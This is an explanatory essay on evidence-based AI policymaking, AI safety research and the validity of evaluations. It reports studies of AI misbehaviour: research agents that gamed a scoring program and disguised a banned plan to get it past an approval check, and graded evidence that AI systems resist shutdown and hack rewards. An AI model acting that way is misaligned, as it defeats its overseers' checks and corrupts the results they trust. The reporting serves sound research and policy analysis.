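# Scientific evidence in AI policymaking, and what governments can act on while AI safety research is immature

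## What it means to base AI policy on evidence

Evidence-based AI policy means making rules for artificial intelligence based on what research can establish about AI systems and their effects. Governments have long regulated medicines and aircraft parts this way. With AI, they have to do so while researchers are still working out how to measure the systems and their effects.

Most of the difficulty concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A tester can find out how well a chess program plays, because that is all it does, but a general-purpose model will attempt nearly any request, from answering a tax question to writing malware. Developers build these models by deep learning, in which an algorithm uses a very large number of examples to adjust billions of internal numbers (the "weights") until the model's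 outputs improve. Developers don't write instructions for each task, so people have to find out what the model can do after it is trained. The most capable models at a given time are known as frontier models. Few companies make them, because each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to measure, prevent or limit that harm. Policymakers mostly see this research in the form of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. One kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows different models to be compared. A few hundred graduate-level science questions with an answer key would be a benchmark. Another kind is red-teaming, in which experts try to trick a model into violating its safety restrictions. Unlike a benchmark, red-teaming has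 no fixed set of tasks, because the experts change their attacks as they go.

### From a hazard to a rule

Turning a scientific finding into a working rule takes five steps. Someone has to identify a hazard and measure it. A regulator then chooses a threshold, writes a rule around it, and checks that people comply. The heartburn drug ranitidine, sold as Zantac, went through all five steps in public.

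The hazard was a contaminant called NDMA. In a petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the testing laboratory Valisure pointed out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes NDMA as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The FDA had known since June 2018 that some blood-pressure drugs contained NDMA. In the summer of 2019 it learned that independent tests had also found NDMA in ranitidine.

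The FDA noticed that an outside laboratory was heating its samples, and heat turns ranitidine into NDMA, so the test itself produced very high readings. The FDA had also published a heated method for the blood-pressure drugs. For ranitidine, it posted a method that needed no heating, then a second one that ran on more common equipment. The readings fell a long way, and regulators abroad who used similar methods also found low levels.

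The threshold comes from rats. In an appendix to the FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024), the derivation starts from the daily dose that gives half the animals tumours, which for NDMA is 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The FDA assumes that risk falls in a straight line with dose. To get from a risk of 1 in 2 down to 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime, it therefore divides the dose by 50,000, and then multiplies by the weight of a 50-kilogram patient:

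0.0959 ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.0000959 milligrams a day, or about 96 nanograms.

Mice tolerate roughly twice as much, so the FDA used the more cautious rat figure. In a 300-milligram daily dose of ranitidine, 96 nanograms comes to 0.32 parts per million. Much of this is convention. The straight line is an assumption, and regulators chose 1 in 100,000 as an acceptable risk for people, which no experiment on rats could show. But anyone who disagrees can see exactly which step to dispute.

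The written guidance is formally nonbinding, though it is backed by binding law on drug manufacturing. It asks manufacturers to assess their products for this family of contaminants, test where they find a risk, and report the changes they make. The FDA is stricter about compliance. In December 2019 it asked companies to test every lot before release and hold back any lot over the limit. It also tested samples itself and published the results by company and lot. In the FDA's *Laboratory Tests*, one lot from the manufacturer Novitium contained 2.85 parts per million, about nine times the limit, while one from Strides contained 0.02. Sanofi's 150-milligram tablets ranged from 0.07 to 2.38 depending on the lot. Many manufacturers recalled their stock.

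The evidence on frontier models is much weaker along the same chain, though not equally weak at every link. Hazard identification is fairly good for some risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, although nobody had managed to measure the size of that hazard.

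This suggests that measurement is the weakest part of the evidence. Chemists can measure NDMA in nanograms, but no comparable unit exists for "help to a novice". Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and that the validity of the measurement is a separate question. Their example is a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that rests on its accuracy at answering maths problems. The two may go together, but the claim needs evidence that they do.

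This weakness also affects the later links. Without an agreed unit of measurement, a regulator cannot set a limit, so developers largely decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating those decisions before release. Lawmakers can still write a rule, but it has to refer to a measurement that others will define later. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, so providers have to work it out. A decent argument for this vagueness is that a detailed technical rule would quickly go out of date, which is how the same paper explains similar restraint among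 US standard-setters.

Checking compliance is also hard, because most frontier models run on their developers' own computers and inspectors can see only what the developer or the law allows. With a medicine, by contrast, anyone can buy a box of tablets and test one with a mass spectrometer.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers may have to make decisions about general-purpose AI before they have clear evidence of what it can do and what risks it brings. Acting on incomplete information may lead them to adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that ineffective measures adopted early can become entrenched. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive too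 late to be used.

Bengio and colleagues sort the underlying difficulties into four categories, the first of which is gaps in scientific understanding. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, that only partly matches what they want from it. Researchers often cannot explain why a given input led to a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

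The second category is information asymmetries between developers and outsiders. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development, and how the model did on internal tests, and they often have more capable models in house than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a copy because training is too expensive. Training costs for the largest models have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the biggest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

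These two categories produce the dilemma. The other two make it worse, and would persist even if the evidence were available now. One is market failures. The harm from an AI system often falls on people who neither made nor bought it, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the developer has too little reason to spend money preventing it. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and courts may struggle to decide whether the developer, the company that built the application or the user should pay. The other category is institutional design and coordination. Legislation takes years, while capabilities change from month to month. Products in healthcare, finance and education rely on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them, and a system that a company builds in one country may cause harm in another.

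More research alone, then, will not resolve the evidence dilemma. Better science would directly help with the first category, but the second requires access to companies, and the last two require incentives and institutions that act on scientific findings.

The dilemma is also older than AI. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described an earlier form of it as the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the usual explanation, which is that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only once people have deployed it at scale and built social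 and economic life around it.

The two dilemmas overlap, but Collingridge's late stage is bad because society has lost control of the technology, whereas waiting in the evidence dilemma is bad because harm may already have happened, even if the technology is still easy to control. AI may also not follow the sequence Collingridge described. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, so the technology is quickly becoming entrenched, but the knowledge that should come with wide use is lagging. Governments could end up knowing too little about AI's effects when it is already hard to control.

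Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge mostly discuss his dilemma and leave out his answers to it. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that people can detect and undo errors without ruinous consequences, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open instead of depending on a few very large units. Ranitidine was easy to correct by that standard because manufacturers could withdraw it and patients had other heartburn drugs. A developer who publishes a model's weights, however, cannot recall them, and an economy that relies heavily on a few models is close to the arrangement Collingridge warned against.

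### Deciding with evidence, and citing it afterwards

A government can use evidence to reach a decision, or it can decide first and then collect evidence to defend the decision. The resulting documents may look identical. Readers can tell them apart by asking what finding would have changed the decision, and whether that was known before the findings came in.

The ranitidine case passes this test because new evidence changed the FDA's decision twice, in opposite directions. In September 2019 the FDA warned the public about NDMA in ranitidine but did not have enough evidence to say whether patients should stop taking the drug. Further tests then showed that NDMA builds up in ranitidine even in normal storage, and more so as the product gets older or warmer. On 1 April 2020 the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw all of it. Many samples had been within the limit, but the FDA could not know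 how long any particular bottle had been stored, or at what temperature. In November 2025, after a new round of safety testing, the FDA (2025) approved a reformulated version.

Policymakers who use evidence still have to judge whether to enforce a threshold in a particular case. When a related contaminant was found in the tuberculosis drug rifampin in 2020, the FDA let manufacturers keep distributing the drug until they could reduce the contamination, because it judged that a shortage would be worse.

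INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, recommends that evaluators establish at the outset which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute. The advice also applies to decisions not to regulate. A ministry that has already decided against regulation can cite the lack of conclusive evidence as easily as another can cite an alarming benchmark score to justify regulating. If the first ministry cannot name any obtainable result that would change its mind, the lack of evidence is not its reason for declining to regulate.

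### When a science is mature enough to regulate by

Evidence can be mature without being certain. The NDMA limit relies on a linear extrapolation from rats to people, but the drug regulators had agreed measures, replicable results, known error rates and independent testers. AI evaluation has a little of each of these.

The most concrete step so far towards agreed measures is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first agreed guidance on good practice from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample, and record every change they make to a test. These instructions are sensible but basic, which reflects how immature the field is in mid-2026, and the document's exclusions show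 this more clearly. It leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, red-teaming, and experiments on how much AI helps people do a task. Together these cover most of what worries safety researchers. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the members have not agreed on what anyone should do in response to a score.

Replication and error rates are in a similar state. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, reports an experiment in which repeated runs of an AI system, with nothing changed between them, disagreed on average on 2.78% of the labels. This modest rate is tolerable for many purposes, provided the people relying on the labels know about it. The British guidance and EU provisions that the paper examines ask for repeated checks or for consistency, but they set no common statistic for reporting such disagreement.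 Keller and colleagues find that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. A regulator comparing two models that score three points apart may then be unable to tell whether the difference is real or noise.

Independent testers matter because a developer has an interest in the result, and the NAAIMES guidance is written for such testers. But independence does not replace the other marks of good evidence. The laboratory that heated its ranitidine samples was independent and was right that the drug had a problem, but its readings were far too high. The FDA could correct them because it had another test method, samples to test, and foreign regulators' results to compare with its own. When an outside evaluator and a developer disagree about a frontier model, a government often has no equivalent way to settle the disagreement.

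## Taking stock of AI safety research, and why it started late

People have written about the dangers of intelligent machines since at least 1960, but most research on AI safety is only a few years old. The reason for the delay affects how long governments will have to make policy without answers. More money and staff could fill the gaps fairly quickly if the field was neglected, but progress will take longer if the questions are hard to study.

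### From Wiener to ChatGPT

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that learning machines might act too fast for people to correct them. He wrote that anyone using such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later, arguing that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are those of the people who programmed it.

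In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, went further and imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

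For decades afterwards, few researchers worked on the problem. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. He reasoned from premises and reported no experiments.

Two years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, described safety problems that researchers could test. Their running example is a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may learn to switch off its cameras, and one rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way. For each problem, they proposed small experiments on the kinds of learning system that existed in 2016.

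OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public attention followed within months. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park and asked for the scientific review that Bengio and colleagues now produce.

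### Why attention came late

Until recently, researchers had no capable systems to experiment on. Nobody in 1965 or 2014 could test whether a model would deceive the people training it, because no model could. The publication record partly supports this explanation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers by topic. Work on deception, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing and grew as models improved. The share of safety papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, roughly when projects begun after ChatGPT's release would have reached a conference.

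But researchers had usable systems well before then. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. And some safety questions never needed a powerful model. One is adversarial robustness, or whether small deliberate changes to an input can fool a system, which was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. A shortage of systems can't explain why the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers between them in 2019.

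Many scientists also found the subject speculative, as Samuel had. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that invoking extreme scenarios could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), have since argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. Safety research grew anyway, probably because researchers can do most of it without holding any view about superintelligence. Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the literature, most of it peer-reviewed, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. They warn that equating the field with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's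 survival, may put off researchers who would otherwise contribute. If they are right, this image may have slowed the field more than the content of its research did.

The evidence that academia also failed to reward safety work is mixed. Casper and colleagues draw on a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who annotated the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Values related to performance far outnumbered those related to user rights or ethical principles. This is good evidence of what the profession admired, but weaker evidence that safety work went unrewarded, because the study looked only at papers that had already succeeded. Citation counts suggest the opposite for later years. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged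 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. A few famous papers could have pulled up that average, but a young researcher in those years still had no obvious reason to think that safety papers would go unread.

The effect of funding is harder to judge. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a verifiable tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from researchers with no detectable tie to either. The method misses an estimated tenth of affiliations, too few to change this result. A shortage of specialised grants may have kept the field small at the start, but its later growth did not depend on them. Companies had far more money, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that business incentives increasingly shape their research priorities. Only 4% of the corporate papers it reviews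 deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. The share among academic papers was only 6%, so commercial pressure can't fully explain the neglect.

The people most worried about future AI also worked apart from those studying present harms such as discrimination. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces the first group partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The paper describes how the movement's ideas spread through forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through career advice and web forums. Of these four channels, only research papers are normal in academia. By building their own institutions, as Transformer puts it, these researchers shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

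This separation better explains why the work was recognised late than why there was little of it. An argument on a web forum can be as good as one in a journal, but an official searching the journals will not find it, and an outside specialist is less likely to have checked it. The separation also affects governments that ask for advice today. According to a talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A ministry that consults a company, a think tank and a professor may therefore hear the same assumptions from all three and mistake them for independent confirmation.

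The arrival of capable systems fits the timing best of these explanations. But ChatGPT also brought publicity and commercial interest, and the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### How large the field is

In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the best-known figure for the size of the field, ETO's estimate that safety made up only 2% of all AI research. ETO's update, with data to the end of 2023, counted about 45,000 safety articles since 2018. The yearly number had grown by 312% over the period, but the share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole was also growing.

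More recent counts, however, show that the number of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of all papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with NeurIPS 2026 still to come.

The conference count gives a higher share for safety research (8.3%) than ETO does (2%), even though its definition of safety is much stricter. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find anything "in the ballpark" of safety and security, and warns that the model makes mistakes. The conference count puts papers on fairness or the truthfulness of model outputs in separate categories. Its share is higher because it divides by the papers accepted at three selective conferences, whereas ETO divides by all AI research with English titles and abstracts. The two counts also cover different periods. Both figures are defensible, and people can quote whichever one suits their case that the field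 is tiny or flourishing, but neither means much unless they also say what counted as safety and what it was a share of.

Even one organisation's figures can change between analyses. ETO's analysis of 2018 to 2023 attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, to authors at American organisations. Its *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 such articles. Because the field is growing, replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, so ETO's corpus or classifier has probably changed. The newer page puts the American share at 21%, which implies a worldwide total of about 56,000 articles. It also shows that output grew by 66% in the United States over the period, compared with 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a low base.

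Researchers disagree about how to define AI safety research as well as how to count it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the simple view that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition is broad enough to include research on biased hiring software, although many people in the field talk as if safety meant catastrophic risk from future systems. A government should probably use the broad definition when it wants to know what evidence exists about harm, and a narrow one when it wants to know how many people are working on a particular danger.

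Few of the conference papers address particular dangers. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 concern interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and 457 concern training methods. Another 55 concern tests for dangerous capabilities. Nine deal with control, which means safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get round them, and three deal with biological risk. Yet concern about biological misuse led developers to add extra safeguards in 2025.

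Publishing habits explain part of this. Much safety research appears in preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, which the conference count excludes. An official who reads only conference proceedings would wrongly conclude that almost nobody studies biological risk from AI. Officials who read the reports and posts must check more of the work themselves, because it may not have been peer reviewed.

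Counts of people are rougher. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed organisations that work on safety and estimated that they employed about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. A list of organisations will miss many university researchers who write a safety paper between other projects, and judging by the conference data, these people now seem to produce most of the papers. The estimate is also more than a year old.

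The acknowledgements in the conference papers give a partial view of who funds the research. Authors credit the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts don't show how much each funder paid, and they leave out what companies spend on their own researchers. Still, philanthropic funding for this work clearly depends on Open Philanthropy. If it changed its priorities, the supply of independent evidence on some questions could shrink quickly, and a government relying on that evidence might want to fund some of it directly.

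### What AI does to the supply of evidence

If a shortage of researchers were the main constraint, AI systems that do research could relieve it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. The study covers ten, among them deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. (Social bias and hallucination are on the list too, although the conference count files such topics outside safety.)

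For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one processor for each attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

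A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any one of them unimproved. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting a single flawed test.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement also held on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

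Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. It may matter more for planning that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so early expert guidance added little on problems like these.

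In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been improving the model against that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the changes would work elsewhere.

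A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model because random variation might produce a higher score. In others, it built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the program that approved its code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

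All of this depended on someone having already built a decent test for each failure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that without such a test, AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not safe. Measurement is already the weakest part of the evidence, so automation will probably add the most evidence where governments are already best informed.

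Experts might catch such errors if they could reliably tell good safety research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that this is difficult even for experienced people. In the study, AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, agreement on the judgements they felt strongly about rose to 68%. Some of the early disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some came from misreading the proposals.

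Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which researchers agreed 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong results on other benchmarks did not guarantee good judgement about research. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers, unlike the models, benefited from discussion.

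Initial agreement among researchers was low, so if a government has one panel of experts choose which safety research to fund, the choice may depend heavily on who is on the panel. Reviewers should at least discuss their scores before settling them, and a funder would do well to support several competing approaches.

AI also makes papers easier to write, but reviewers still have to read them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that scientists in the same areas went on to publish. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Polished writing, once a rough sign of the effort put into a paper, is becoming less reliable as one.

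Monthly submissions to arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once, which Boboris calls a stopgap while staff improve their moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

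The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to available volunteer hours, when AI tools let researchers get from question to result much faster. The objection has some force for safety research, which depends heavily on preprints to keep up with new models. So far, though, the limit has not reduced total submissions, and a limit on each author does little if the number of authors keeps growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

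An earlier arXiv restriction may affect policymakers more. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because AI had made poor ones so easy to write. Officials without time to read hundreds of technical papers rely on reviews to learn what a field has established. They will now wait longer for these reviews or turn to summaries that nobody has screened.

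## Judging what a safety test shows

Officials who can't wait for a screened review have to read test results themselves. A result usually reaches them as a claim about a model with a score attached, and the claim is often broader than the score can support. Five questions help to find out how much broader:

1. What exactly is the claim? "It answers chemistry questions" needs much less evidence than "it reasons like a chemist".
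2. What did the tester measure? A reader needs to know the tasks, the scoring rule and the version of the model.
3. What was the set-up? Scores depend on the model's tools and instructions, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on.
4. How uncertain is the result? This depends on the number of runs and on whether they were independent of one another.
5. Would the result hold in ordinary use?

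In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reduce judging a test to checking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Safety tests also need to be checked for set-up and uncertainty. A different set-up can move a score by 30 points, and a safety claim is often a claim that something almost never happens, which takes a great many runs to support.

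### Matching the test to the claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score, so a test can be valid for one interpretation and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

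The further a claim about a model goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook algebra problems, because the two draw on similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, since expert reasoning also involves things the problems barely test, such as common sense and adaptability.

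A safety test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. If a model misleads people only because its instructions told it to pursue a goal at any cost, a test of deception may be measuring obedience instead. Researchers can partly check for such problems with statistics. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together, in a pattern that distinguishes them from scores on tests of other abilities.

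Content validity is whether a test covers all the important parts of a property. For example, to spread on its own, a model would have to copy itself to a new computer, pay for it and avoid detection. A test that covers only copying has poor content validity.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a developer's evidence of general capability does not show that a customer's workflow preserves those conditions. The paper therefore recommends that the organisation deploying the system justify using it in that workflow. It also warns against averaging everything into a single risk score, because a strong result in one area can hide a serious weakness in another.

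The framework also includes criterion validity, which is whether a score agrees with an established standard. Safety tests seldom have such a standard. Consequential validity, also in the framework, concerns the effects of using the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. Some developers have presented GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, which the benchmark largely doesn't support. Such interpretations can have legal effects, because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks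 as one indicator for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

An imperfect test like GPQA can still support a narrow claim, which may be all a ministry needs.

### How well researchers build benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for these problems across the field. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed each article against a common list of questions.

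Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the researchers took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

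Reusing convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths exam whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A benchmark that borrows these questions cannot show how a model handles awkward numbers.

Their eight recommendations address these faults. People who build a benchmark should:

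- define the property they want to measure;
- measure only that property;
- choose representative tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for models that have already seen the answers;
- compare models with proper statistics;
- study the errors that models make;
- explain why the test is valid.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They find GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but are less comfortable with using it as a test of logical reasoning.

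The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which matters for safety because companies publish many of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, five in six articles compared results without any statistics, so an official should ask for error bars rather than assume that someone has calculated them.

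### The evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to grade research on loss of control, one of the most disputed risks. The paper defines this as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and it concentrates on systems that seek power and resist correction. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that developers have to assess if they follow the EU's code of practice.

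Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how this could happen to identify eight properties that would contribute to it. They chose 19 studies of those properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to grade. Three of the authors separately rated each pair's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they kept the majority rating.

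Uuk and colleagues used fixed rules to turn the ratings into verdicts. If a study had any "insufficient" rating, its evidence counted as "speculative". If it had at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" one, it made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if it had found evidence against the property. The remaining studies counted as weak evidence for or against the property. The verdict on each property then depended on the balance of its studies. The researchers also estimated how the verdicts would change if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

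| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | With strict scoring | With generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that happens to fit the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
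| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring used for training) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
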